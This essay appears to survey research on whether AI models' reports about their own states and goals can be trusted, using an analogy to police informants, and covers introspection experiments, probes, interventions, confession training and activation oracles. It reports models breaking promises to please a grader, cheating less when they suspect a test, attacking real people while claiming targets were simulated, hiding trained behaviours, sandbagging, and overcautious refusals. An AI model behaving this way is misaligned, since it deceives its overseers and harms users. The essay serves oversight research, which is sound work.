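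In November, Ferrara (*All Quiet on the Neural Front*, 2026) repeated the test with an activation pattern that other researchers had linked to pain. Ferrara added the pattern to models while they worked on neutral tasks, then asked what had changed. Qwen2.5-32B did not name pain in any of 2,880 trials with an injected pattern. Without the extra training that removes its stock denial of feelings, it reported that nothing had changed in all 17,640 answers. Yet a probe could distinguish injected pain from injected sadness almost perfectly, and the injected pain changed what the model did. Given a choice between deleting a user's photographs and turning on a desk lamp, the model deleted the photographs in at least 80 per cent of trials with injected pain, compared with at most 29 per cent with injected sadness.

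"Pain" may not be the right name for this state. When Ferrara had the 7- and 8-billion-parameter models complete "I feel:" under the injection, they produced words like "guilty" and "worthless" but no words for physical pain. If the state is closer to shame, we shouldn't expect a model to report pain. But that doesn't explain why Qwen2.5-32B answered that nothing had changed, which was false whatever the state was. It would have given that answer with or without the injection, so the answer is no evidence that the state was absent.

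### What happens inside a model that notices

Researchers have replied to these doubts by looking for the parts of a network that produce the reports. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (Macar, Yang and colleagues, 2026) does this for Gemma3-27B, a Google model. Lindsey co-wrote the paper, so it is not an independent defence of the original result. It describes features called gates, which are most active when nothing has been injected and push the model towards answering "No". A great many other features each respond to particular kinds of disturbance and reduce the gates' activity. If they reduce it enough, the model can report an injection.

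Macar and colleagues tested this account by resetting the gates to their normal values during an injection. The detection rate fell from 39.5 to 10.1 per cent. They also tested whether some concepts merely push the model towards "Yes". If a single direction in the activations were responsible, an injection and its exact opposite should never both trigger a detection. But among concepts the model detected well, both did in 23 per cent of the pairs they tried.

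The ability seems to come from the same training that teaches models to deny things. After supervised fine-tuning, OLMo-3.1-32B, a larger and later relative of Šekrst's model, claimed injections at least as often when there was none as when there was one. It began to tell the two cases apart only after preference optimisation. The same stage of training can teach a model to say "No" and connect that "No" to whether anything has happened, so knowing that training produced an answer is not enough to dismiss it.

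Training can also make a model's "No" less informative. When Macar and colleagues removed the direction in Gemma's activations that underlies refusals, the model's detection rate for injections of moderate strength rose from 10.8 to 63.8 per cent, while its false alarm rate rose from zero to 7.3 per cent. By the same arithmetic, a "No" from the original model would lower an even chance of an injection to 47 per cent, and a "No" from the altered model would lower it to 28 per cent. Ferrara's models that did not report the changes may also have an unused ability to do so, since one of them learned to report them after modest training.

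*A mechanistic study of language model introspection*, published in September, uses a task that a model cannot solve just by sensing that something is strange. Zou and colleagues showed three smaller models ten labelled words and injected a concept at one of them or at none. The model had to give the label of the affected word or answer "none", and the researchers counted only its first token. On average, the models named the right word in 44 to 66 per cent of injection trials, compared with the 10 per cent expected from guessing among the words.

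The researchers traced this to two small groups of attention heads, the units that carry out attention within a layer. One group affects whether the model reports a position, and the other affects which position it reports. The researchers combined the first group's outputs from a run with an injection at one word with the second group's outputs from a run with an injection at another. If the model named a word, it was usually one from the second run. So which word the model names, and not just whether it names one, depends on where the injection was.

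The task favoured the models, because Zou and colleagues kept only the 300 concepts that each model had located best in earlier trials. The false-alarm rate was also sometimes very high. When the labels were digits in shuffled order, Llama-3.1-8B named a position in 87 per cent of trials with no injection.

Locating an injection may also be easier than it sounds. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) altered one of nine sentences inside OLMo 3 32B and trained a probe to find which. The probe did much better than chance even on an untrained network with random weights, so the change leaves a trace that is easy to find. The trained base model named the right sentence in 89.6 per cent of trials when the researchers made the change at the first layer, but in only 37.7 per cent when they made it six layers later. A failure at one layer, like those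 in Ferrara's experiments, therefore does not show that a model is generally unable to make such reports.

Together, the experiments support only the conclusion that some models have pathways connecting certain internal disturbances to certain answers, and that the answers change when researchers interrupt those pathways. In the 2026 version of *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey also favours the explanation that models have several narrow circuits rather than a general ability to inspect their own thoughts. A pathway that leads a model to answer "yes" when a concept is injected is no reason to believe its explanation of how it added two numbers.

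### Could an outsider have said the same?

Any passer-by could have described the car in *Alabama v. White*. The corresponding question for a self-report is whether the model has privileged access, meaning information about itself that it can use and an outside observer of its behaviour cannot. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (Aoki, Takatsuki et al., 2026) gives hunger as an example. A person can tell they are hungry without watching themselves, while others have to judge from the person's face or words.

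One way to test for privileged access is to compare a model's predictions of its own behaviour with a second model's predictions of that behaviour. Binder and colleagues did this in 2024. As Lederman and Mahowald describe the result, the first model's predictions were more accurate, even though the second had been trained on records of the first model's behaviour. The first model therefore seems to have used something beyond those records. But it had been specially trained for the task, and Singh and colleagues point out that it could have succeeded by working through the hypothetical case and using the answer it produced. That would be privileged access, but it would not involve inspecting an internal state.

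Song and colleagues challenged other researchers' claim that a model could tell, from a sentence it had just written, whether its own temperature was high or low. Temperature is a setting that controls how much chance enters into the choice of each token. According to Aoki and colleagues, Song's team asked for a "crazy" sentence or a "factual" one. The model generally reported a high temperature after writing a crazy sentence and a low one after writing a factual sentence, whatever the setting was. A different model that read the same prompt and sentence judged the temperature just as well, so the first model was apparently judging its own writing as any reader would.

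An outsider can sometimes make a correct claim about a model's activations without seeing them. Ji-An and colleagues sorted sentences into two groups according to a model's activations, showed the model some examples, and asked it to sort new ones. The model did well, but Singh and colleagues found that simple classifiers trained only on the words of each sentence did as well or better. The model may therefore not have needed access to its own states. When Singh and colleagues defined the groups by a direction in the activations unrelated to the sentences' meaning, the model did little better than always giving the more common answer.

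A report that an outsider could match may still be true, just as people are often right about one another. But the model isn't serving as a witness to its own workings in that case, so investigators should give its report no more weight than one from any careful reader of the conversation. An easy test is to give the transcript to another model and ask it the same question.

### Preferences that a model learned from choices alone

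Most of these experiments concern states that a researcher has just forced on a model. Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau, in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, studied a case closer to a real self-report, in which a model acquired a preference in training and went on to use it. They gave each of 100 characters random tastes, set by five weights between −100 and 100. Gregor Samsa, for example, might care a great deal about the noise of a washing machine and less about its price. To calculate an item's value to a character, they scaled each of the item's five attributes to that attribute's range, multiplied it by the character's weight for it, and added the results. They then trained Qwen3-32B to choose between two items as each character would. The training examples contained only choices and never mentioned the weights.

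In separate conversations, the researchers asked the model how heavily it weighed each attribute. Because the tastes were random, the model could not infer the answer from common sense or text from the internet, and it could not look back at its earlier choices. The researchers then compared three sets of weights: the ones they had assigned, the ones that best explained the model's choices, and the ones it reported. Decision performance is the correlation between the first two sets, and faithfulness is the correlation between the last two.

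Good decisions did not show that a model's reports were accurate. After 1,000 training steps, the model had mostly learned the tastes (decision performance 0.82) but could barely describe them (faithfulness about 0.25). After 3,000 steps, decision performance had risen to 0.92 and faithfulness to 0.83, although nobody had trained the model to report anything. Smaller Qwen models learned to choose about as well but never learned to describe their choices, and by the end, two of them gave reports that tended to be the opposite of their behaviour.

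The difference seems to depend on where in the network the model stores the preference. When Atkinson and colleagues removed the trained changes layer by layer, the faithful version of the model lost its preferences five to six layers earlier than the unfaithful one. They then retrained a 14-billion-parameter model that had not learned to report faithfully, changing only the first 10, 15 or 20 of its 40 layers, and its reports became markedly more faithful. They suspect that the parts of a network that put things into words can use a preference only if it is available early enough.

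They then looked for a sign of grounding that they could check without reading the reports. They trained 32 pairs of new models, building one model in each pair on the early version of the 32-billion-parameter model and the other on the late version. Both models in a pair learned the same new character's tastes and chose well, but only the one built on the late version reported its preferences accurately. For each model, the researchers estimated how much each part of the newly trained weights contributed to its choices and to its reports. They scored the similarity of the two patterns on a scale where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. The models that reported accurately averaged 0.34, and the others averaged 0.08.

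An intervention supported the estimate. The researchers switched on only the parts that mattered most for one task, then tested the model on the other. The faithful models needed 8 to 12 times fewer parts to recover the same share of the full effect. In these models, largely the same weights produce both the choice and the description of it, as a grounded report requires.

The similarity score separates the two groups much better than it classifies a single model. Scores varied more in the faithful group (standard deviation 0.26) than in the unfaithful group (0.10). If the scores in each group roughly followed a bell curve, a cut-off at 0.18 would wrongly reject about 27 per cent of the faithful models and wrongly accept about 16 per cent of the unfaithful ones. Atkinson and colleagues regard a high score as good evidence of faithfulness but a low one as weak evidence against it. They suggest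 that a faithful model with a low score might be a "correct confabulator", which gives the right answer without using the preference.

The 32 pairs are also not fully independent. All the faithful models came from one version of Qwen and all the unfaithful ones from another, so some of the gap may reflect other differences between the two versions. Another test avoids this problem by comparing the model's reports about 100 characters within the early version alone. In that test, the correlation between similarity and faithfulness was only 0.197, which accounts for about 4 per cent of the variation. An investigator with one model and one report could not rely on the score, although it might help a developer compare two ways of training a model.

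### When a report deserves further checking

Further checks take time, and some reports don't justify it. A claim must first be definite enough that some finding could count against it. "I weighed the options carefully" rules out almost nothing, while "price mattered more to me than noise" predicts particular choices.

The answer should also stay the same when investigators reword the question in ways that have nothing to do with the state. A changed answer does not by itself show that the model is making things up, because new wording can change the model's state as well as its description of that state. *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance* (2026) compares this to patients who report less pain after taking a sugar pill. Their reports may be accurate, because the pill may have changed how they feel. But a report that changes with irrelevant wording is poor evidence about anything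 the wording should not affect, such as how well a task is going.

There should also be some evidence that the model can report this kind of state. The best evidence comes from experiments in which researchers induce the state themselves and count both hits and false alarms, with strange prompts among the controls. Success at reporting one kind of state, such as an injected concept, doesn't show that the model can report another, such as a preference, a goal or the cause of its behavior. If no such test exists, investigators can at least check whether an outsider who reads the conversation gives the same answer.

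The hit rate matters most for denials. Investigators should give weight to "I have no hidden goal" only if the model usually reports such a goal when it has one. Otherwise, they should treat the denial as if the model had not answered.

A claim that fails these tests can still be true, and investigators may have good reasons to look into it. Ferrara's probes found the injected states without using the models' reports. But when a claim fails the tests, the other evidence has to establish it by itself, as it would if the police received a tip from someone who could not have known.

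## Second step: judge the model's record and its reasons to misreport

An informant who was in a position to know may still lie, so courts also ask about his veracity. Police usually cite his record, as Marsh did for Hereford, and consider what he hopes to gain. Investigators can ask about a language model's record and its reasons to misreport too, although those reasons come from its training.

### How well self-reports have predicted behaviour

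Investigators can seldom check a model's claims about its hidden states, but they can check its claims about its habits. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras (2026) gave 25 models from 17 developers a set of 300 questions about habits typical of chatbots, such as refusing harmless requests or adding disclaimers nobody asked for. Each model answered every question 30 times, and the answers fell into five traits, including guardedness and verbosity. Contreras then collected 2,500 responses to everyday requests. A panel of three language models rated all the responses for the same traits, and 151 people rated 300 of them.

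The people and the panel agreed fairly well about which models showed more of a trait, with an average correlation of 0.51. The average correlation between the models' self-reports and the human ratings was only 0.09. Noise in the human ratings can't explain this, since Contreras estimated that the ratings were reliable enough to allow correlations of 0.55 to 0.78. People rated guardedness most reliably, yet self-reported guardedness correlated at −0.14 with their ratings. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, described itself as far less guarded than the average model, and people rated it slightly more guarded. The highest correlation between self-reports and human ratings was 0.40, for verbosity, but with 25 models even that could be chance. The models had described themselves in much the same way 30 times, so their consistency didn't show that they were accurate.

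A model's self-reports can predict its behaviour better when the questions are narrower. Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, asked 11 models what they intended to do in a particular task and then gave them the task. In three tasks (a risky card game, a test of resisting pressure to agree, and a test of stating confidence honestly), intentions and related attitudes predicted behaviour with an average correlation of 0.40, about as well as people's intentions predict what they do. Answers about broad personality traits predicted almost nothing. In a fourth task, on implicit bias, the more firmly a model said it would avoid stereotypes, the more stereotyped its answers were. The correlation across the tasks also differed widely between models, at 0.75 for Claude 4.5 Haiku and −0.53 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

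In these tests the questions and the task were in one conversation, so the model could read its own answers before it acted. When Kocielnik and colleagues moved the task to a new conversation, the link remained for honesty and implicit bias but disappeared for yielding to pressure. For yielding, the models had apparently been acting in line with answers they could still see, not reporting a stable habit. An investigator who wants to predict how a model will behave in later conversations should therefore question it in one conversation and test it in another.

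A model can also predict its own behaviour correctly without self-knowledge. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) had models predict how often they would misbehave or make mistakes in nine tests, for example by cheating, lying under pressure or giving up a correct answer when a user objects. Predicted and actual rates had a correlation of 0.04 when the models saw only a description of the situation, and 0.24 when they saw the exact test questions. But each model's answers about what "capable AI agents in general" would do predicted its behaviour slightly better, at 0.28, and other models' predictions about *themselves* predicted it better still, at 0.35. Recent large models such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 showed no clear improvement, though the study could have missed a small one. For most of these behaviours, investigators would have learned more by measuring how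 other models behave, which gave a correlation of 0.53.

### Why a good record transfers only partly

Some models will have a good record on the claims investigators can check, but that record may not extend to the claims they can't. In Justice White's example of the two apartments, an informant who is right about Apartment 201 may know nothing about Apartment 607. Language models pose a further problem because developers, too, can correct a model's mistakes only on claims they can check.

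Suppose a model was right about 90 of 100 checkable claims. It might report on all its states equally well, or it might be right 90 per cent of the time where developers could correct it and only half the time elsewhere. Its record would look the same in both cases, so investigators could not tell them apart even with 1,000 more checkable claims. If they thought the two equally likely, they should expect the model to be right about 70 per cent of the time on claims that nobody can check. The record is still useful because it rules out a model that is careless about everything.

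A model's record on one question may not even carry over to another question about the same behaviour. In *Do Language Models Know Their Own Constraints?* (2026), fine-tuning taught a model to leave certain ingredients out of recipes, which raised its compliance from 4 to 90 per cent. But when the researchers asked it to list its constraints, it scored 0.16 out of 5, down from 0.48 before the training. It still had some access to what it had learned, because its statements about avoiding particular ingredients were more accurate than a probe's. The most useful record therefore covers the same kind of claim and the same form of question, and ideally comes from experiments in which researchers had planted the answer.

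### What training rewards

A jail informant gets more leniency if the prosecution finds his testimony useful, and testimony can be useful without being true. Training can put similar pressure on a language model. In reinforcement learning, the model produces answers, a grader (a person, a reward model or an automatic test) scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. If "I have no hidden goals" scores higher than an awkward or alarming answer, the model will learn to say it has none. This can happen without anyone intending it, and whether or not the model has a hidden goal.

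Blandfort and Pawar found a bias of this kind. In the six tests where a high rate meant harmful behaviour, models predicted rates 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general. In a test of ability, they predicted higher scores for themselves. Blandfort and Pawar added this comparison after seeing their results, so it needs replicating, but one would expect differences in this direction if training rewards harmless-sounding answers.

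Investigators can allow for this bias because it runs in one direction. An admission of a harmful habit is more credible than a denial, unless the model's training rewarded admissions. Investigators should therefore also ask the developer what the training rewarded, and request the instructions for graders and the example answers about the model itself, which are the closest equivalent to a written plea deal. A prosecutor normally knows what an informant has been promised, but a model's incentives come from past training and can still affect its reports when nobody is offering a reward.

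### A promise that depended on the grader

Beyond a few flattering sentences, a model might also learn the more general strategy of working out what the grader wants and doing it. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls this reward-seeking. It is hard to detect because, whenever the grader rewards what the developers want, a model that aims to please the grader behaves exactly like one that aims to do what its developers want.

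The researchers, from OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research, separated the two by changing what a model believed. They fine-tuned two copies of the same model on invented documents, such as memos and news articles. One copy learned that the grader rewarded finishing the task at any cost, while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. The other learned the reverse. The documents described what each party wanted but not how any model had behaved, so the copies had no example to imitate. Any difference in how the two copies then behave shows whose wishes the model follows.

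Each copy had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain file-editing tool, and then had to choose between keeping the promise and completing a coding task. Højmark and colleagues tested versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in one training run:

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when it believed the grader wanted the task finished | Broke the promise when it believed the grader wanted honesty |
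|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The promise was a self-report about what the model would do. Late in training, its reliability depended mostly on what the model had learned about the grader. A second test, in which the model could falsify a report to regulators, gave a similar result.

One reason for caution is that the o3 versions had no safety training, so they were not the model that OpenAI released. The pull towards the grader on neutral matters of coding style also grew over the training run on average, but the growth was weak or uncertain on some tasks. The method itself had mixed results when Højmark and colleagues tried it on three models that they had trained to please a known party. It identified the right party for the models trained to please the grader or OpenAI's leadership, but for the model trained to please users, it pointed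 slightly towards the grader on three of four tasks. They suspect that the training had not worked well on this model.

If a model is a reward-seeker, a good test record is weak evidence of how it will behave when it isn't being graded. Similarly, MI5 built up the record of its double agent Garbo because it expected the Germans to check it.

### Models that suspect a test

A model can adjust its behaviour to a test only if it suspects it is being tested, and recent models often suspect this. In Anthropic's audit of its Claude Mythos 5.2, a judge model found signs in 43 per cent of transcripts that awareness of a test had affected the model's behaviour, compared with 32 per cent for the earlier Opus 5. But Anthropic gave little indication of how large the effect was or whether it made the model look better or worse, as cheema (2026) complains in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation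 awareness*.

Developers can also monitor a model in ordinary use, typically by having a second model review its actions and written reasoning. But this may be getting harder. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models before release, and according to its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), those tests indicate that several of the properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening.

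A model's behaviour in a test may depend more on what it thinks the test is for than on whether it suspects a test. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models in safety tests and in similar situations in real use. The models did worse in the tests, whereas models on their best behaviour would be expected to do better. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but describing what the test measured changed the results substantially. A false description of the purpose moved the results in the opposite direction from a true one.

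An informal experiment by peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, fits this pattern. Claude Fable 5.2's rate of cheating fell from 34 to 7 per cent when one added line told it that its task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. The rate for the previous version, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57 to 53 per cent. The experiment used a single task, and peralice calls the results tentative.

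Asking a model a question such as "Do you have hidden goals?" makes both the purpose of the question and the acceptable answer obvious. Investigators can learn more by comparing the answer with the model's behavior in ordinary work, where nothing suggests that anyone is studying its goals.

A model's remarks about being in a test also need corroboration. In July 2026, during an AISI test of hacking ability, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in simulations for *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. The model frequently reasoned, with invalid justifications, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when the researchers asked it directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. A model that says it thought it was only in a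 test may be honestly mistaken, but it can also say this as an excuse.

### Training a model to confess

Developers have also tried to train models to report more truthfully. In *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions* (2025), Joglekar and colleagues at OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 to follow its answer, when asked, with a confession that said whether it had kept to its instructions. They rewarded the confession only for honesty, and it did not affect the answer's score. A model that had cheated could therefore admit it without losing the reward for cheating, much as a witness with immunity can admit a crime. The trained model often confessed to misconduct that its main answer had hidden.

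The method depends on the grader being able to recognise an honest confession. The grader can do this when the record of the model's actions shows the misconduct, such as a broken instruction, but an outsider who read the same record could have written much the same confession. When the confession concerns a hidden motive, the grader usually has nothing to check it against, and developers have to hope that honesty about visible misconduct carries over to motives. A confession can also be a learned habit. Investigators should stop giving admissions extra weight once training rewards them, because they no longer go against the model's incentives.

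### Training a model to report what it has learned

Another approach gives a model practice on behaviours that researchers have planted, so that they know the right answer even when the conversation does not reveal it. Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, start with a model M and fine-tune it, which adds a change δ to its weights. They then train an adapter A, a small set of extra weights, so that the fine-tuned model can describe how it has changed. The order of addition makes no difference:

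(M + δ) + A = (M + A) + δ.

The left side is a changed model that has learned to describe itself, and the right side is a trained interpreter, M + A, that describes a change someone has made to it. Both are the same network, so the mathematics does not settle whether its report is the witness's own testimony or an expert's reading of the witness.

In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) applied the idea on a larger scale. They planted behaviours in hundreds of copies of Llama-3.3-70B, ranging from mentioning tidal pools in every conversation to playing down fire risks, and trained one adapter to make all the copies describe their behaviours. A second stage of training rewarded accurate reports over invented ones. They then tested the adapter on AuditBench, a set of 56 models with hidden behaviours and training against admitting them. An automated investigator with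 the adapter identified the behaviour in 59 per cent of attempts, compared with 53 per cent for the next-best tool. An attempt counted as a success if at least one of ten guesses was right. The adapter itself produced at least one correct description for 50 of the 56 models.

The adapter was worse at explaining why a model behaved as it did. Shenoy and colleagues tried it on a copy of the model that Marks and colleagues had trained to exploit flaws in reward models. With the adapter, the model reported 16 of its 52 planted habits, compared with 2 without it, but it never mentioned the goal behind them, to score well with reward models.

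The adapter's main weakness is false reports. When the researchers applied it to two models that secretly underperformed on tests, 33 per cent of the answers mentioned deliberate underperformance, compared with 15.8 per cent of the answers from models that did not deliberately underperform. The likelihood ratio is about 2, so one such answer would raise a 50 per cent probability of deliberate underperformance only to about 68 per cent. Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026), in *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, found that where the adapter missed a behaviour, it consistently reported wrong ones. They built a different adapter for each model from that model's training data. These adapters detected all seven planted behaviours and roughly halved the rate of false reports, but an investigator needs the training data to use this method.

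There is evidence both that such reports are grounded in the model and that the adapter has merely learned what confessions sound like. Shenoy and colleagues used the same adapter for every model, so when its reports follow the planted behaviours, they must depend on differences in the models' weights. Very small adapters also worked fairly well, which suggests that the information was already in the models and easy to bring out. Yet many of the false reports described behaviours from the adapter's own training set. When that set included models with harmless roles, the rate at which the adapter correctly reported misaligned behaviour in one group of test models fell from 40.5 to 25.6 per cent, although the test models were the same. An adapter's report therefore reflects both the model and the adapter's training, and Shenoy and colleagues do not claim that it amounts to introspection in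 the strict sense.

Training can also change the behaviour a model is reporting on. Blandfort and Pawar fine-tuned four models on records of their own behaviour. The models got better at predicting the kind of behaviour in those records, but the training also changed how they behaved, so their predictions partly described their behaviour before training. The improvement did not extend to other kinds of behaviour. Investigators should measure a model's behaviour again after any such training and judge its self-reports against the new measurements.

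### Keeping some checks out of training

Developers who find a good check on self-reports may be tempted to train on it by rewarding a model whenever its reports pass. This can make the check uninformative, because the model may learn only to satisfy the check instead of learning to report accurately. If false reports then pass almost as often as true ones, the likelihood ratio falls towards 1.

So developers should keep some checks out of training. A check that played no part in training could still contradict a self-report, so its agreement is stronger evidence. Police hold back some facts about a crime for a similar reason. The sources that graders used to judge whether a confession was honest are poor corroboration for later confessions, because training has already pushed the model to agree with them.

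Choosing between versions of a model is also a form of optimisation. If a developer trains 20 versions and releases the one that does best on a check, that version's good score is partly a result of the selection. Developers should therefore record every use of a check and show investigators the record. If developers hold a check back from training, they can't use it to correct the model directly. When it reveals a problem, they can look for the cause, change the training and test again, but each repetition lets the check influence the model a little more. After many rounds, the check has in effect become part of the training, and the developers need a new one.

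## Third step: choose the sources that will check the report

Investigators can check a claim against the text that goes into a model and comes out of it, against the model's activations, or against what happens when they change either. A source that suits one claim may be useless for another, much as telephone records can show that two people spoke but not what they said.

### Behaviour and transcripts

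The easiest source to obtain is the model's behaviour over many runs. If a model says it recommended a washing machine because of the price, investigators can raise the price, leave everything else alone, and ask again. They need to run both versions many times, because the answers vary by chance. If the model recommends the machine about half the time at either price, 100 runs of each version can easily show a difference of 10 percentage points by chance. With 1,000 runs of each, that would hardly ever happen. To check a standing preference, investigators can vary several attributes at once and estimate the weight of each from the model's choices, as Atkinson and colleagues did.

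Behaviour often doesn't show how a model reached its answer. A model that carries the one when adding and a model that estimates the total can give the same answers. Removing a supposed cause to see whether the behaviour changes can also miss a real cause, if another cause would have produced the same behaviour. If the washing machine was also the quietest, the model might have recommended it at any price, even though it relied on the price in the original conversation.

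Investigators can also give the transcript to a second language model, including any reasoning the first model wrote down. The second model has all the text, so it is a good check on claims about what the user asked for or what the first model did. On claims about hidden states, it can only judge what a model in that situation would probably do. It is still worth using on every claim, because it provides a baseline for more elaborate tools. If a tool that uses activations does no better than a second model with the transcript, investigators have no reason to think the tool found anything beyond the text.

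### Linear probes

The simplest tool for examining activations is a linear probe. Researchers collect activations from many texts, label each one (for example, as coming from a true or a false statement), and fit a list of weights w and a constant b. For a new activation h, the probe computes

w·h + b = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + b,

and a score above zero counts as a yes. A trained probe costs almost nothing to run, so investigators can apply it to every token. But it can detect only a property that researchers thought of in advance and could find examples of.

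A probe may also learn something other than what its labels were meant to teach. Barez and colleagues note that a probe for parts of speech can succeed by detecting how common a word is, and that a probe that is flexible enough can score well by exploiting noise. *Beyond Decodability* describes a safeguard called a control task, which Hewitt and Liang proposed in 2019. Researchers train the same kind of probe on arbitrary labels, and if it does nearly as well, the original probe's success is little evidence about the model.

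Probes for deception have had a similar problem. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) describes probes that separated honest from deceptive answers by Llama-3.3-70B almost perfectly, but also responded to some texts merely about deception. A probe like that might flag a model that was helping someone write a spy novel. The paper also cites a comparison of lie detectors on seven kinds of lie, in which every detector did worst where the transcript alone could not expose the lie, which is where investigators most need help from the activations.

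### Information that a model has but does not use

Even a probe that detects the right property shows only that the information is present in the activations. The model may not use it, just as a company may have a warning letter in its files that nobody read before making a decision.

Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, compared what a probe relies on with what the model relies on. Their probe separates true from false statements in Gemma-2-9B, which they had told to answer deceptively. They split the activations into features with a sparse autoencoder, a network that approximates each activation as a sum,

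h ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …,

where each d is a fixed direction and each f is how active that feature is. They then ranked 16,384 features in two ways: by how closely each feature's direction matched the probe's weights, and by how strongly the model's choice between "True" and "False" responded to a small change in the feature. Only 12 features were in the top 100 of both lists.

Next, they subtracted some of the features from the activation and let the model continue. Removing 16 features that ranked high on both lists changed the model's answer for 13 per cent of statements, and removing 54 changed it for 27 per cent. Removing features that only the probe relied on changed about 6 per cent of answers, and removing random features changed about 1 per cent. The gap was narrower on statements that Tiwari and colleagues had not used for the rankings, with 12 per cent of answers changing for the shared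 features and 8.5 per cent for the probe's own. The probe's features therefore had some effect on the model's answers, but the probe's weights alone were a poor guide to which features the model used.

Only an intervention could have shown this. Two models could be identical up to layer 20 but differ in whether their later layers use a piece of information in the layer-20 activations. Any tool that examines only layer 20 would give the same result for both. To tell them apart, investigators have to change the information and see whether the output changes. *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* (2026) describes one such method, amnesic probing, in which researchers erase what a probe detects and check whether the model's predictions change.

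### How interventions go wrong

An intervention can change nothing even when the model uses the information. In *From Correlation to Cause*, Munigety (2026) studied how GPT-2 small, an early language model, completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a book to". Munigety used activation patching, which involves running a model on two prompts that differ in one respect, copying some activations from the first run into the second, and measuring how far the second prediction moves toward the first. Copying the output of a single attention head in layer 9 fully restored the prediction.

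Munigety's results for features from a sparse autoencoder were less clear. Some features were far more active for one name than for the others. Removing one of them reduced the right name's lead, which averaged 3.7, by 0.7. Yet with 15 removed at once, the model still chose the right name on 98 per cent of prompts. The features contributed to the answer, but the model could usually answer correctly without them, presumably because other parts of the network carried the same information. Features that responded more selectively to one name also tended to have less effect (a correlation of −0.56), so a highly selective feature may not be important.

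An intervention that changes the answer as predicted is therefore strong evidence that the model uses the information, but one that changes nothing is only weak evidence that it doesn't. Dalton's attempts to switch carries on and off in Olmo-3-7B were inconclusive for the same reason.

An intervention can also change an answer by damaging the model. Tiwari and colleagues guarded against this by checking that Gemma still answered "True" or "False" every time, and by removing random features for comparison. Sometimes nobody can find a clean intervention. In *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026), a probe worked well on the multimodal model BAGEL, but removing what it detected also harmed performance on control tasks. The paper concludes that the information was entangled with the model's general abilities. It also points out that probing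 every layer takes much less compute than intervening at every layer, so investigators usually probe first to decide where to intervene.

### Features and circuits

A sparse autoencoder is trained to rebuild activations from a small number of active features. This training needs no labelled examples, so the autoencoder can reveal something that nobody had thought to look for. Researchers work out afterwards what each feature stands for by reading the texts that activate it most, and they can misread a feature. The set of features is also never complete.

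A source's gaps can include what investigators most need to find. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder on ordinary text and applied it to the model that Marks and colleagues had taught to exploit flaws in reward models. The autoencoder had features for some of the model's odd habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes, but none for the idea of flaws in reward models, which explained all the habits. In earlier work, automated investigators using a sparse autoencoder had found that explanation only when the autoencoder's training text included documents about the flaws.

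Circuit tracing links features into a chain from the prompt to the answer, as in the study of how Claude adds 36 and 59. It is the most useful source for checking a claim about how a model reached its answer, because it shows a sequence of steps, while a probe shows a single state. But the links are estimates, so investigators should confirm the important ones by intervening, as Lindsey and colleagues did for that sum.

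### Tools that turn activations into words

The logit lens is the simplest activation reader. It applies the model's final conversion into token probabilities to an earlier layer's activations and lists the most likely tokens. If a model is completing "The chemical symbol for the element with atomic number 26 is", the list at a middle layer might include "iron", although the model will write "Fe". The method needs no training, but it treats a middle layer as if it were the last. It also produces only single tokens, so it could not express a claim such as "the user's motives are bad".

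An activation oracle can answer in sentences. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, fine-tuned language models to answer written questions about another model's activations. The question comes with a placeholder token, and at that token the software adds the other model's activation v to the oracle's own activation h:

h′ = h + ‖h‖ v/‖v‖.

The double bars mean length, so the software scales v to the length of h before adding it. This is much like concept injection, except that the aim is to learn what v contains. The oracles trained on about a million examples with known answers, including questions about hidden instructions, yes-or-no questions about a text, and predicting nearby words.

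Karvonen and colleagues tested one oracle on 20 versions of Gemma-2-9B, each trained to hint at a secret word without saying it. The oracle named the word 21 per cent of the time, compared with 4 per cent for the best earlier method based on the model's internals.

An oracle can also get answers right by reconstructing the surrounding text from the activations and then reasoning from it, as any reader of the transcript could. To test whether oracles can recover information that isn't in the text, Karvonen and colleagues taught models facts about invented people, such as their favourite foods, and then gave the oracles activations from a sentence that contained only a person's name. The oracles recovered only some of these facts, answering about 14 per cent of questions correctly for the open models and 35 per cent for Claude 3.5 Haiku.

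### When an oracle is guessing

A wrong answer from an oracle looks just like a right one. Karvonen and colleagues warn that their oracles often answer even when they have little to go on, because they were never trained to express uncertainty. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech, 2026) reports that people who tried the oracles on safety tasks found about half of the free-text answers too generic to check. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained their own oracles, simple rewordings of the question changed the scores by up to 10 per cent.

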